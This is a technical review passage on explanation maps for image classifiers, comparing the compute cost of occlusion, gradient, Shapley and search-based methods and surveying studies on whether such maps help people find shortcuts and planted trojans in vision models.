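The gradient and KernelSHAP differed by 0.4 in both cases, so a careful reader would have called each result a tie. On 100 ImageNet pictures, the gradient ranked first in all three searches, but the settings chosen for KernelSHAP cut the gradient's lead from 3.79 to 0.45. A search like this can therefore hide a difference between methods even when it can't reverse their order.

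As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues rank the methods under every combination of settings and average the ranks. Across their four datasets, LRP averaged 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and the plain gradient 0.41, where 0 means a method always ranked first. The gradient came last on average, although it had ranked first on three of the four datasets with the settings they initially picked from the literature. The ranks varied so much between settings that the small gap between LRP and KernelSHAP means little. The evaluator also still has to choose which settings to include, and could favour one method by adding several similar fill-ins that suit it. Choosing the settings before running the test would make that harder, as would publishing the result for each combination alongside the average.

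## What each method costs

Repeating a test under many combinations of settings is practical only if each map takes little compute. A plain gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, while exact Shapley values for 50 regions would take over a quadrillion forward passes.

### Passes for one photograph

The cost of sliding a square across a picture depends on the picture's width w, the square's width p and the step s:

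runs = ( ⌊(w − p)/s⌋ + 1 )²

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a 32-pixel square moved 8 pixels at a time has (224 − 32)/8 + 1 = 25 positions in each direction, or 625 in all. With steps of 2, which Fleuret uses for the maps in his lecture, it has 97 in each direction and 9,409 in all. Halving the step roughly quadruples the cost, but the size of the square hardly matters. A 16-pixel square moved in steps of 8 takes 729 runs.

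| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad, 50 noisy copies | 50 | 50 |
| Integrated gradients, 20 to 300 steps | 20 to 300 | 20 to 300 |
| 50 superpixels, one at a time | 50 + 1 = 51 | 0 |
| 32-pixel square, steps of 8 | 25² = 625 | 0 |
| 32-pixel square, steps of 2 | 97² = 9,409 | 0 |
| Shapley values, 100 sampled orders of 50 regions | 100 × 49 + 2 = 4,902 | 0 |
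| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 | 0 |
| Exact Shapley values, 50 regions | 2⁵⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 0 |

Removing 50 superpixels one at a time takes 51 forward passes, because the classifier also has to run on the untouched photograph. Integrated gradients with 50 steps takes longer, since each step needs a forward pass and a backward pass, and a backward pass takes roughly as long as one or two forward passes. Gradients are much faster than removal only when a single gradient is enough.

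Sampling several fill-ins for each hidden region multiplies the number of runs. Wei and colleagues try ten random colours for each of 200 superpixels, which takes 2,000 runs. Prediction difference analysis with patches of 10 by 10 pixels, moved one pixel at a time with ten draws each, takes 215² × 10 = 462,250 runs. Nakandala, Kumar and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Incremental and Approximate Inference for Faster Occlusion-based Deep CNN Explanations*, cite a similar case where one image took 500,000 runs and an hour, even on a graphics processor (GPU). At 1,000 images a second, the exact Shapley values would take about 36,000 years.

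### From one photograph to an accuracy drop

Measuring the accuracy drop for each of 50 fixed regions, such as the cells of a grid, requires hiding the regions one at a time in every image. For ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, that takes 50 × 50,000 = 2.5 million passes, plus 50,000 for the unaltered images, or about 42 minutes at 1,000 images a second. At the same speed, RISE maps for these images, with 8,000 masks each, would take 400 million passes, or more than four and a half days.

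Using a random sample of 1,000 pictures instead of all 50,000 cuts the number of forward passes from 2.5 million to 50,000, but it makes the standard error of each accuracy drop about seven times as large (√50 ≈ 7). In the earlier example, the standard error was 1.4 points with 1,000 pictures, so it would be about 0.2 points with all 50,000. The smaller sample is enough to detect a drop of 24 points, but not to rank regions whose drops differ by half a point.

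Retraining takes far more computation. A typical ResNet-50 training run goes through ImageNet's 1.3 million training images 90 times, which requires 117 million forward passes and as many backward passes. If each backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, one training run is equivalent to about 350 million forward passes. Retraining once for each of 50 regions would take the equivalent of about 17.6 billion, some 7,000 times as many as hiding the regions from the already trained network. Fine-tuning one network for all the tests, as Hesse and colleagues did, avoids most of this computation.

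### What batching changes

The runs in an occlusion map are independent, so a GPU can process many masked images in one batch. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic. Nakandala and colleagues found that batching alone sped up occlusion by less than a factor of two. Spreading the work over ten GPUs shortens the wait further but means paying for all ten. Neither approach lowers the bill for a commercial interface that charges per image.

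Batches also take up memory. Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues looked for a faster replacement for occlusion in a system that detects prostate cancer in tissue slides (*Beyond Occlusion*, 2025). Occlusion took 1.06 seconds and 36.3 gigabytes of GPU memory for each tile of a slide. HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that multiplies each cell of a feature map by its own gradient instead of by the map's average gradient, took 0.08 seconds and 1.6 gigabytes. The time for all 87 slides fell from 3.3 days to 2 hours, which is about 40 times as fast. HiResCAM was only 13 times as fast per tile, so part of the gain probably came from the team's own implementation of it.

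The faster maps scored better than occlusion on ROAD, and a pathologist confirmed that they marked the patterns that indicate cancer. But he also noted many more false positives for some patterns with HiResCAM, and only a third method, CAM, also marked the patterns of healthy tissue. The paper's claim that the change had no negative effect on quality is therefore slightly overstated.

### The price of better fill-ins and repeated checks

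Filling a hole with grey takes almost no computation, but a diffusion model may need 50 steps to fill one, and each step runs a network that can be much larger than the classifier. At 50 steps per fill, filling 50 regions ten times each takes 25,000 runs of the diffusion network, while testing the filled images takes 500 runs of the classifier. The filled images can be saved, however, and used to test any number of classifiers.

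*Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis*, a method for networks that recognise actions in video, also samples its fill-ins but avoids most of the extra runs. *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (2022) estimates the output for a filled picture x′ from the gradient at the original x:

f(x′) ≈ f(x) + Σ_i (x′_i − x_i) · ∂f/∂x_i

The same gradient is then used for every region and every sample. The paper justifies this on the grounds that the hidden region is small, but a region with a small area can still change greatly in brightness. The result is gradient times input with a different baseline, and it fails in the same way when the score does not change linearly with the pixel values.

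Checking a map against other segmentations takes relatively few classifier runs if each check uses leave-one-out. The check suggested earlier, with 50, 100 and 200 superpixels at two levels of compactness and a grid in two positions, takes 2 × (50 + 100 + 200) = 700 runs for the superpixels and about 100 for the grids. A second fill-in doubles the total to about 1,600, which is still fewer than a single RISE map takes. With 4,000 random masks for each of the eight segmentations, the check would take 32,000 runs, or 64,000 with both fill-ins.

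### Cheaper maps from removal

The simplest way to reduce computation is to use fewer, larger regions. Going from 200 superpixels to 50 cuts the computation for a leave-one-out map to a quarter, but each score then covers more of the image and is more likely to combine unrelated parts, such as an ear and a sleeve.

Adding random masks gives diminishing returns, because halving the sampling error takes four times as many masks. In Pihlgren and Främling's tests, 400 masks did nearly as well as several thousand. With RISE's formula, even 50 did better than leave-one-out, which took almost the same number of runs. When only a few runs are possible, it may therefore be better to hide regions in random combinations than one at a time, unless the goal is to measure the effect of hiding one particular region.

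A coarse-to-fine search first moves the square in large steps, then returns with small steps to the areas where the probability fell most. If the first step is s₁, the second s₂ and the share of the picture searched again r, Nakandala and colleagues give the saving as

speed-up = s₁² / (s₂² + r · s₁²)

Occlusion can be run in two rounds, first with large steps over the whole image and then with small steps over a fraction r of it. With steps of 8 pixels and then 2, and r = 1/4, this reduces the number of classifier runs by a factor of 64/(4 + 16) = 3.2 compared with using steps of 2 everywhere. Larger first steps can't raise this factor above 1/r, which is 4 here, and they make the first round more likely to miss small pieces of evidence. The second round can't recover an area that the first one ruled out.

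Nakandala and colleagues also reduce the computation without changing the map. Covering a small square of a photograph leaves most of its pixels unchanged, and each output of a convolutional layer depends on only a small neighbourhood of its input. Their tool, Krypton, therefore stores every layer's output for the original photograph and recalculates only the part that the square affects. That part grows from layer to layer. A filter 3 pixels wide, moved one pixel at a time, widens a changed area from 32 pixels to 34, the next such layer widens it to 36, and in the last layers it may cover the layer's whole output.

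Krypton produced exact occlusion maps up to 5 times as fast. Adding coarse-to-fine search and a limit on how far the changed area may grow made it up to 35 times as fast, but somewhat reduced the quality of the map. The tool needs access to the network's layers, so it loses one of occlusion's main advantages, which is working without that access. It would also do little to speed up occlusion on a standard vision transformer, where attention can spread a change in one patch to all the others in the first layer.

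### Greedy search over sets of regions

Greedy search spends more than leave-one-out in order to take account of shared evidence. It builds a ranking by adding one region at a time, each time trying all the remaining regions and keeping the one that helps most. With v(X) for the output when only the regions in X are visible and U for the full set, a common measure of how good a set is adds two parts:

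F(X) = v(X) + [ v(U) − v(U without X) ]

F adds how well a set of regions supports the label on its own to how much the output falls when the set is hidden. In the photograph of two beagles, where either dog is enough for the label, the first dog alone gives F = 1 + (1 − 1) = 1. Adding the second gives 1 + (1 − 0) = 2, while adding a patch of grass never raises F. Greedy search therefore ranks both dogs above the grass, whereas leave-one-out gives all three regions zero.

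With n regions, the search tries n sets in the first round, n − 1 in the second and so on, for a total of n(n + 1)/2 sets. Each set needs two runs, one with it visible and one with it hidden, so the search takes n(n + 1) runs, or 2,550 for 50 regions and 10,100 for 100. Batching can combine the runs within a round, but the next round can't begin until the search has picked a region in the current one.

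Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, try to avoid rescoring every region in every round. Their algorithm works in phases:

1. Score every remaining region once, given those already chosen, and accept the best.
2. Put regions that gained nearly as much into a pool, discard those that gained almost nothing, and leave the rest for the next phase.
3. Rescore only the most promising regions in the pool, 16 at a time in the tests with 50 regions, and accept or postpone them.
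4. Start a new phase when the gains fall well below that of the last region accepted.

The table shows results for a ResNet-101 on 5,000 ImageNet pictures that it classified correctly. HSIC measures the statistical dependence between random masks and the model's output.

| Method | Model evaluations | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Not counted | 0.465 | 0.364 |
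| Integrated gradients | Not counted | 0.506 | 0.335 |
| RISE | 5,000 | 0.608 | 0.243 |
| HSIC | 1,536 | 0.613 | 0.223 |
| Greedy search | 1,744 | 0.793 | 0.145 |
| PhaseWin | 908 | 0.767 | 0.156 |

Greedy search needed only 1,744 evaluations, which suggests that SLIC produced about 41 regions on average when asked for 50. PhaseWin needed roughly half as many evaluations and kept 97 per cent of the insertion score. It kept 92.5 per cent on average over nine tests with three networks.

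Both searches have a large advantage in this comparison because they choose regions by nearly the same quantities that the test measures. They may also find masked pictures to which the network responds strangely. On pictures that the ResNet-101 misclassified, greedy search found sets of regions that raised the probability of the correct class to 0.66 on average, compared with 0.25 for the order given by the plain gradient. The search may have found evidence that the network had failed to use in the full picture, or it may have found combinations of regions and fill-in that just happened to raise the probability.

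Gu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the number of evaluations PhaseWin needs grows in proportion to the number of regions rather than to its square. One condition is that adding a region never lowers F, which fails when a region counts against the class. Another is that the regions fall into a fixed number of groups, with most of the gain coming from the first region of each group. Their measured counts grew faster than that. For an object detector on a collection of everyday photographs, going from 50 to 100 regions raised PhaseWin's evaluations from 537 to 2,853, a factor of 5.3, while greedy search's rose by a factor of 4. PhaseWin therefore saved a smaller share of evaluations with 100 regions than with 50. The window and the stopping rule also changed, so this is not a clean test of the theory.

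### A better starting point

A search that starts with poorly chosen regions can take many rounds to recover. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) proposes two ways to choose the first few regions together.

CoPAIR merges neighbouring regions into a few coarse groups, tests each group alone, then tests all pairs of the best ones. The search starts from the regions in the best group or pair. TRACE draws random sets of exactly k regions and keeps the highest-scoring ones. It then makes the regions that appear often in those sets more likely in the next draw, and repeats. The computation it needs depends on the number of draws, not the number of regions. However, the user must choose k in advance, and two runs on the same picture can give different sets.

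Both methods were tested on correctly classified images, using about 64 regions. CLIP RN101 is an image network trained to match images with captions. The evaluation count includes the evaluations used to find the starting point.

| Search | ResNet-101: evaluations | Insertion | CLIP RN101: evaluations | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 4,080 | 0.841 | 4,080 | 0.668 |
| Greedy after CoPAIR | 3,650 | 0.839 | 3,390 | 0.704 |
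| Greedy after TRACE | 3,730 | 0.848 | 3,580 | 0.685 |
| PhaseWin | 1,750 | 0.804 | 1,790 | 0.569 |
| PhaseWin after CoPAIR | 1,490 | 0.815 | 1,670 | 0.669 |
| PhaseWin after TRACE | 1,520 | 0.821 | 1,760 | 0.638 |

On CLIP RN101, PhaseWin after CoPAIR matched plain greedy search with about 40 per cent of the evaluations. But the deletion scores got worse. Greedy search after TRACE scored 0.142 instead of 0.130 on the ResNet-101, and 0.072 instead of 0.046 on CLIP RN101. This is probably because TRACE, as used in these tests, searches for sets that support the label when visible, without measuring the effect of hiding them.

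Forward passes use less memory than backward passes, a difference that counting passes doesn't show. A backward pass needs the stored outputs of many layers, which take up a lot of memory in a large model. On a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, TRACE used 7.2 gigabytes and took 15.8 seconds per picture. A gradient-based method took 11.3 seconds but used 27.1 gigabytes, or 16.0 after special engineering.

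### Explainers that predict the effect of removal

Someone who needs maps for many pictures can train a second network to produce them. *FastSHAP* (2021) introduced an explainer that estimates Shapley values in a single forward pass. It learns from a weighted least-squares formula for the Shapley value, so its training pictures don't need precomputed Shapley values. *Reinforcement Explanation Learning* (2021) instead trains a program to search for the relevant regions. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it took 1.5 to 1.9 seconds per picture, compared with 8.9 seconds for RISE.

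*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) describes AHA, an explainer trained to do well on the deletion and insertion tests themselves. During training, AHA produces a map and ranks the cells of a grid by their average score. The top cells are then hidden in 16 steps and revealed in another 16. Training adjusts AHA so that the class probability falls quickly as cells are hidden and rises quickly as they are revealed. An ordinary ranking changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient, so the method uses a soft ranking, in which a cell can be partly hidden.

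The table gives the time per map for a vision transformer and the insertion score minus the deletion score, averaged over three fill-ins. TIS removes sets of tokens, and MDA searches for the best order of patches for each picture.

| Method | Seconds | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.014 | 0.212 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.251 | 0.369 |
| TIS | 1.167 | 0.496 |
| MDA | 13.645 | 0.456 |
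| AHA | 0.016 | 0.473 |
| AHA, adjusted to each picture in 3 steps | 0.547 | 0.527 |

The 0.016 seconds don't include training AHA's explainer. It trains once on each of ImageNet's 1.3 million training pictures, using 32 masked versions of each, which takes about 42 million forward passes through the classifier and as many backward passes. If a backward pass takes as much compute as a forward one, the same compute could make RISE maps with 8,000 masks each for about 10,000 pictures, or leave-one-out maps with 50 superpixels each for 1.6 million. Training an explainer can be worthwhile for a company that checks every picture its classifier handles, but hardly for someone who wants to examine 200 of the classifier's mistakes.

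Each new classifier also needs a new explainer, trained on pictures that resemble those it will explain. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) tries to avoid training a new explainer each time by adding a learned difference in weights to other transformers, which can then produce a map in one pass. A more basic weakness is that a learned explainer predicts the effect of hiding parts of a picture without actually hiding them. Its predictions are least reliable for unusual pictures, which are often the ones that matter to someone looking for faults. AHA's optional adjustment reduces this problem by running masked versions of the picture through the classifier.

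### Gradients to propose, removal to check

A compromise that takes less computation than full occlusion is to use the gradient to choose which regions to hide. An experimenter can compute one gradient map, pool it over 50 superpixels, and hide the five highest-ranked superpixels and five random others, one at a time. This takes 11 forward passes and one backward pass instead of 51 forward passes, and it still measures the score drop for each of the top-ranked regions. But saturated evidence has a gradient of zero, so the 100-pixel ear would never rank among the top five. The random superpixels give some warning of this problem. If hiding them lowers the score as much as hiding the top five, the gradient is a poor guide for that image. Integrated gradients would select regions better but take more computation.

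Dual-Evidence Attribution (March 2026) combines the two kinds of map instead of using one to select regions for the other. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, designed it for segmentation models, which label every pixel of a picture. The output it explains is the average probability of a class within the object's outline. The removal map R comes from hiding the cells of a grid one at a time, which takes 196 runs for a grid of 14 by 14. The gradient map G multiplies gradients by activations inside the network. After rescaling both to run from 0 to 1, the method computes for each pixel

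A = α · G · (1 + β · R) + (1 − α) · R, with α = 0.65 and β = 0.35

A pixel with G = 0.8 and R = 0.8 scores 0.67 + 0.28 = 0.95. With G = 0.8 and R = 0 it scores 0.52, and with G = 0 and R = 0.8 it scores only 0.28. The formula gives extra weight to pixels where both values are high, but a strong gradient still raises the score considerably where hiding the cell had no effect.

In every completed run, on two datasets with three segmentation models, the combined map did better on the deletion test than either of two gradient maps. The removal map alone did better still. The combined map showed finer detail than the removal map, and it changed less when Sakib and colleagues added slight noise or blur to the image. It takes slightly more computation because it needs all the same masked runs plus a gradient, so it makes sense for someone who wants a steadier map and can accept the extra computation.

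## Which method helps people find faults in real models?

A map that is stable or quick to compute is worth having only if it helps someone find out what a classifier relies on and where it fails. In applied work, different methods often highlight substantially different regions, but anyone who checks a classifier with a single method assumes that another would roughly agree.

### Lung sounds, landforms and minerals

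In *Patient-level validation of a foundation-model pipeline for pediatric lung sounds*, Akbasli and Serin (2026) applied occlusion and integrated gradients, a gradient method, to networks that recognise crackles and wheezes in children's breathing. The networks take in a spectrogram, a picture of a sound with time along one axis and pitch along the other. Akbasli and Serin divided each spectrogram into 96 patches, replaced one patch at a time with the clip's median value, and recorded how far the probability of the true class fell. The median rank correlation between these occlusion maps and integrated gradients for the same sounds was 0.09 for a network that separates normal from abnormal sounds, and 0.13 for one that tells normal sounds, crackles and wheezes apart.

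Correlations this low mean that at least one of the two maps is a poor guide to what the other measures as important, but they don't show which to trust. Removing patches in the order given by the occlusion maps lowered the probability faster than removing them at random. This supports occlusion, although the test removes patches just as occlusion does. In a less favourable check on the first network, the occlusion maps agreed better with maps from a copy whose classification head had random weights (0.19) than with integrated gradients. Akbasli and Serin advise caution in reading any individual map.

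The occlusion maps did show a suspicious pattern when averaged over many sounds. For normal sounds, 67.9 per cent of the first network's positive attribution lay above about 1,780 hertz, although a filter had already removed most of the sound above 1,800 hertz. When Akbasli and Serin blanked out that band and retrained, the AUC was 0.969, compared with 0.967 before. This shows that a network can do without the band but, as with the signs in the dog-show example, it doesn't show that the original network ignored it.

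Hsu and Li (2023), in *Explainable GeoAI*, compared three methods on a VGG16 classifier, using 826 remote-sensing images of craters, volcanoes, river bends and other landforms. They counted how many of the resulting maps met each of six goals. The last column gives the number of images to which each goal applied.

| Goal | Occlusion | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
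| Marks several objects of one type | 30% | 71% | 79% | 73 |
| Marks several features of one object | 31% | 81% | 89% | 214 |
| Follows the object's shape | 76% | 44% | 79% | 826 |
| Marks the important regions | 81% | 58% | 87% | 826 |
| Stays clear despite other high-contrast areas | 86% | 87% | 53% | 207 |
| Stays clear when the object blends in | 82% | 78% | 50% | 152 |

Occlusion did badly on the first two goals for the same reason that leave-one-out misses the two beagles. In a picture with several volcanoes, its map marked only one. Hsu and Li measured the probability after softmax, which was 1.00 for that picture, so some drops in the score before softmax may not have shown up. Integrated gradients found all the volcanoes but also highlighted ridges and shorelines unrelated to the label.

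These percentages come from comparing maps with what a person sees in the picture, so a map that marks every volcano meets the goal even if the network relied on only one. The table is therefore better evidence of how the methods differ than of which is right. Hsu and Li recommend using several methods together.

Geologists identify minerals by viewing thin slices of rock under plane-polarised and cross-polarised light. In *Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis*, Wood, Karakuş and Eyüpoğlu (2026) studied a vision transformer that takes in both views of a grain. They compared Grad-CAM with four methods based on the transformer's attention, two of which also use gradients. The methods produced quite different maps for the same grain. To test whether any of the maps ranked regions usefully, the original experiment used 30 grains from 29 slices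 and replaced SLIC superpixels with the mean colour, following each map's ranking.

Wood and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on 30 grains, which were too few to tell whether its maps are better than a random order. On the cross-polarised view, Grad-CAM scored 0.232, compared with 0.183 for a random order (higher is better), and it beat the random order on 20 of the 30 grains. But once they allowed for having made 41 comparisons, every confidence interval included zero. The intervals were so wide that effects as large as the ones they observed could have gone undetected, so the maps may still be better than random.

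Hiding a whole view gave more definite results. Across 706 correctly classified grains, blanking the cross-polarised view lowered the probability of the true class by 0.419 on average, compared with 0.281 for the plane-polarised view. For the three quartz categories, blanking the plane-polarised view had the larger effect. Geologists normally recognise polycrystalline quartz by patterns that appear under cross-polarised light, so the network may be using something else, such as the grain's outline. However, the differences for quartz were only 0.025 to 0.051, and the surviving records aren't enough to estimate their error.

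### Planted shortcuts

A shortcut is an incidental cue that correlates with the label in the training data, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. Researchers test whether maps reveal shortcuts by planting one in the training data and checking whether the maps highlight it.

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested both families this way. In one experiment, networks learned to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two collections. During training, 90 per cent of the sick patients came from one collection, and in the test 90 per cent came from the other, so a network that had learned to recognise the source would do badly. In another, networks learned to detect pneumonia, and the misleading cue was whether the X-ray had passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. Viviano and colleagues measured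 how well each map's top pixels overlapped with the area where the evidence should be, with 1 meaning a perfect overlap. For the heart, this area was a circle that left out the edges of the picture, and for pneumonia it was the boxes that mark the disease.

| | Heart, shortcut | Heart, no shortcut | Pneumonia, shortcut | Pneumonia, no shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's AUC | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
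| Overlap, plain gradient | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Overlap, integrated gradients | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Overlap, occlusion | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

The heart shortcut lowered the overlap by about the same amount for all three methods, 0.08 or 0.09 compared with a network without the shortcut. For pneumonia, the gradient maps changed more than the occlusion maps. Neither result favors occlusion. A person checking a real classifier also has no version without the shortcut to compare it with, and would hardly notice that an overlap was 0.41 instead of 0.49.

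Viviano and colleagues also came to doubt that maps can diagnose whether a network has overfitted. They tried several ways of training networks to ignore the misleading areas, expecting better maps and better predictions to go together. This held on an artificial dataset but often failed on the X-rays, where one technique raised the AUC for pneumonia from 0.20 to 0.68 while the overlap of the occlusion maps fell from 0.08 to 0.04. They add that their samples were small, their shortcuts were unusually strong, and some misleading cues may have been inside the marked areas.

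A map can also fail to reveal a fault because the cue is missing from the picture. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a patch added to the training images. When it then misclassified a test image without the patch, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep. Occlusion would have had the same difficulty, since it can only hide what is in the picture. The paper found the fault by identifying the training images that had most influenced the prediction, and these showed sheep with the patch.

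*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) added a tag to X-rays used to judge the age of children's bones, then used four attribution methods to make maps for images with and without the tag. As the title suggests, its focus is shortcuts that nobody suspects. Someone who already suspects a tag can collect images that contain it, or cover it and measure how much accuracy drops.

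Even when the cue is in the image, knowing its location may not be enough to identify the fault. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) compares a classifier for "big nose" with one for "pointy nose". Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all highlighted the nose for both, although the two classifiers tend to respond in opposite directions. Occlusion would presumably highlight the nose too. No map of this kind can show whether a classifier relies on the nose's size or its shape.

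### Sixteen methods and a smiley face

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted a different kind of fault, called a trojan, by fine-tuning a ResNet-50 to give particular wrong labels in response to particular triggers. For example, when a smiley emoji patch was pasted anywhere in a picture, the model classified the picture as "bullfrog" 95.8 per cent of the time. They then used 16 attribution methods to make maps of pictures containing such patches, and compared the maps with the patches' true positions.

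Casper and colleagues report that most of the methods struggled to beat an edge detector at locating the patch, which should have been easy because the patch was visible and almost entirely responsible for the label. Measured by average error per pixel, nearly all of them also did worse than a blank map. Occlusion was the only consistent exception.

This is one of the clearest results in occlusion's favour, but a blank map is harder to beat than it sounds. A patch of 64 by 64 pixels covers about 8 per cent of a picture of 224 by 224, so if the true map is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere, a blank map has an average error of about 0.08. A gradient map with its highest values on the patch can still do worse if it has faint values across the rest of the picture, even though a person looking at it might find the patch at once. Occlusion has an advantage on this measure because its map stays close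 to zero wherever hiding a square makes no difference.

### OSCAR: searching a whole test set

Looking at maps one by one is slow, and it works only for cues that people can see. A network can tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray or a brain scan by signs that doctors may not notice. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method for finding shortcuts based on such signs across a whole test set. The user has to name the suspected attribute, such as sex, and have labels for it.

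1. Take the model under test and train two more. One predicts the suspected attribute, such as sex. The other does the original task but learns from data in which the attribute and the label are balanced.
2. Make a map of every test image with each model, average it within each region, and rank the regions.
3. Take each region's median rank over all the images. This gives one ranking of regions per model.
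4. Use the balanced model's ranking to predict the other two rankings, and correlate what is left over.

In symbols, with R for a ranking and R̂ for its prediction from the balanced model, the measure is

ρ = correlation( R_test − R̂_test , R_attribute − R̂_attribute )

A high correlation means that the model under test differs from the balanced model in the same image regions as a model that detects the attribute. Suppose the balanced model's ranking predicts that the chin will rank 40th for both of the other models, but it ranks 10th for both. The chin then raises the correlation, and a map of each region's contribution shows where the suspected shortcut lies.

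Achara and colleagues tried this on photographs of faces, with hair colour as the task and gender as the shortcut. The training set had 4,975 blond women and 4,975 men who were not blond, but only 25 blond men and 25 women who were not blond. For a ResNet-50, the correlation ρ was 0.96 or 0.97 whether the regions were squares or superpixels, and the contributions came largely from the lower part of the face. As they added more pictures of the two rare groups to the training set, ρ fell and eventually turned negative. On chest X-rays, where the shortcut was sex, ρ began at about 0.9 and fell towards zero, and the contributions were spread over much of the image.

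A further check confirmed that OSCAR measures more than whether the network contains information about gender. A simple classifier could read gender from the network's last features almost as well after balanced training (AUC 0.972) as after skewed training (0.982), but the balanced network relied on that information much less.

The maps also helped to repair one of the networks. Achara and colleagues turned down the features in regions linked to the shortcut and turned up those in regions linked to the task. This raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on its worst combination of hair colour and gender from 20.8 to 74.8 per cent. When they moved the same weights to other parts of the image, accuracy averaged 21.1 per cent. A second network improved less on the faces, from 17.2 to 38.0 per cent. On chest X-rays, one network gained about four points and the other lost one.

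OSCAR can use any attribution method, but these experiments mostly used Grad-CAM, so they don't help in choosing between gradients and occlusion. OSCAR also requires images that line up, as faces and X-rays roughly do. It found where the misleading evidence was, but the maps weren't needed to discover the fault. The test set already had labels for gender, so the low accuracy on blond men and dark-haired women would have revealed it.

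### Do maps help people predict a classifier?

A map might point to the right region without helping its reader understand the classifier. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) tested this in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* with 1,150 people recruited online. Participants saw five pictures with the classifier's answer to each, and most groups also saw maps. They then predicted the classifier's answers to seven new pictures, without maps. Each person did this three times. One group got no maps, and another got maps of visually striking areas, made without the classifier.

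There were three tasks, each with about 240 people spread over eight groups:

- **Husky or wolf.** The classifier had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass.
- **Two families of leaves.** Non-experts can't easily tell them apart, so participants had to learn from the classifier what to look for.
- **Kit fox or red fox.** A ResNet-50 often confused these ImageNet classes, and half of the answers shown were wrong.

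The score is the accuracy of the group with maps divided by the accuracy of the group without them, averaged over the three rounds. A score of 1 means the maps made no difference.

| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not based on the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
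| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |

Maps helped most with the husky and wolf classifier. In the last round, people without maps correctly predicted 62.9 per cent of its answers, compared with 78.1 per cent for people who had seen occlusion maps and 84.1 per cent for those who had seen Grad-CAM maps. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were all significantly better than no map. The type of map explained about 9 per cent of the variation between participants (η² = 0.089), which Colin and colleagues call a medium effect.

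On the leaves the effect was about half as large (η² = 0.042), and only the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients did significantly better than having no map. SmoothGrad was the only method to do so on both tasks. It makes sense that coarse maps did best when the clue was a whole background and fine ones when it was a vein or the edge of a leaf. But occlusion scored 1.10 and the plain gradient 1.13, so the fact that only the gradient's result was significant is little evidence that it is the better method.

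No map helped people with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect that this is the nose problem again: when two classes look alike in the regions that matter, a map shows people where to look but not what to look for. They found that the more similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, the less useful the maps were. Across the tasks where maps did help, the methods with the best deletion scores tended to be among the least useful to people, so ranking maps by deletion may favor the wrong methods for this purpose.

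The participants were not machine-learning engineers, and they had five to eight minutes. An engineer could zoom in, try other pictures and cover parts of them. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) studied a decision closer to an engineer's. It trained a network on birds pasted onto skies and dogs pasted onto bamboo forests, then showed people maps made with gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. It warns that even when a method can expose the false backgrounds, people who see its maps may not make reliable decisions.

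### Is this useful engineering?

Stephen Casper and his colleagues argue that attribution maps can only describe how a network responds to pictures its user already has. For that purpose, they say, running the network on those pictures and looking at its mistakes may work just as well. They cite one task on which example images helped people more than maps did. They also point out that few researchers have used interpretability tools of any kind to find previously unknown faults. In the cases they know of where attribution maps helped find faults, the maps guided searches for small changes to a text that would fool a language model.

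Researchers had planted or already knew about nearly all the shortcuts in the experiments above. Earlier studies had also revealed the identification codes on scanned documents, which LIME found when its regions were text boxes.

The husky experiment is a partial answer, because the group without maps did almost exactly what Casper and colleagues recommend. They looked at the same kinds of pictures with the classifier's answers beside them, and they understood the classifier less well than people who also had Grad-CAM, occlusion or SmoothGrad maps. But they saw only 15 examples each. With hundreds of pictures sorted by error, they might have noticed the snow without maps.

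OSCAR addresses another part of the criticism because it had a practical use in repairing the hair-colour classifier. A list of wrong answers would not have shown which parts of the face the classifier should rely on less. But Achara and colleagues compared OSCAR with shuffled weights, not with retraining on more balanced data, which is the obvious alternative for anyone who can collect the pictures. It is therefore still unclear whether OSCAR is a competitive way to repair classifiers. The lung-sound study used its maps more modestly. They suggested that a filtered-out band might matter, and a retraining experiment then checked whether it was needed.

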